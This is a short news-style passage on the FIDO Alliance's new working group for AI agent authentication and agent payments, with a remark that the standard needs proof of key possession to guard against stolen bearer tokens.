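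The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, set up a working group on agent authentication on 28 April, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The announcement also covers payments by agents, with initial contributions from Google and Mastercard. The Alliance says that companies are building agent commerce without agreed standards for trust and authorization. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the authentication group aims to let agents sign in for users without holding the users' raw credentials, and to let users audit and revoke that access. A bearer token already lets an agent sign in without the user's password, so the standard will protect against stolen tokens only if it also requires the agent to prove it holds a key.
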